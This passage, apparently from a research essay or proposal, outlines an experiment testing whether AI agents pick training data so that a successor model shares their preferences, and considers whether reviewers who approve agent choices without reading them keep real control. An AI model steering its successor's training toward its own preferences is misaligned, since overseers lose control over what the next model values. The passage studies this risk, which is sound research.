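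A second experiment would test whether agents choose training data because of what the new model will do later. The researchers could offer each agent two datasets that lead to equal scores, one of which also makes the new model share one of the agent's preferences. They would tell half the agents that the new model will take over their research, and the other half that it will be deleted after scoring. If agents favoured the preference-sharing dataset only when told the model would survive, they would be using training as a means to a later end. The update rule would process either dataset in the same way, so the foresight would belong to the agents.

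How much control people actually have also matters. The records of a real pipeline could show how often reviewers reject an agent's choice, whether they understand what they approve, and whether anyone changes the objective after seeing the results. If reviewers approve almost everything because they have no time to read it, the people in charge may still have chosen the goal, but the agents will have decided most of what it means in practice.
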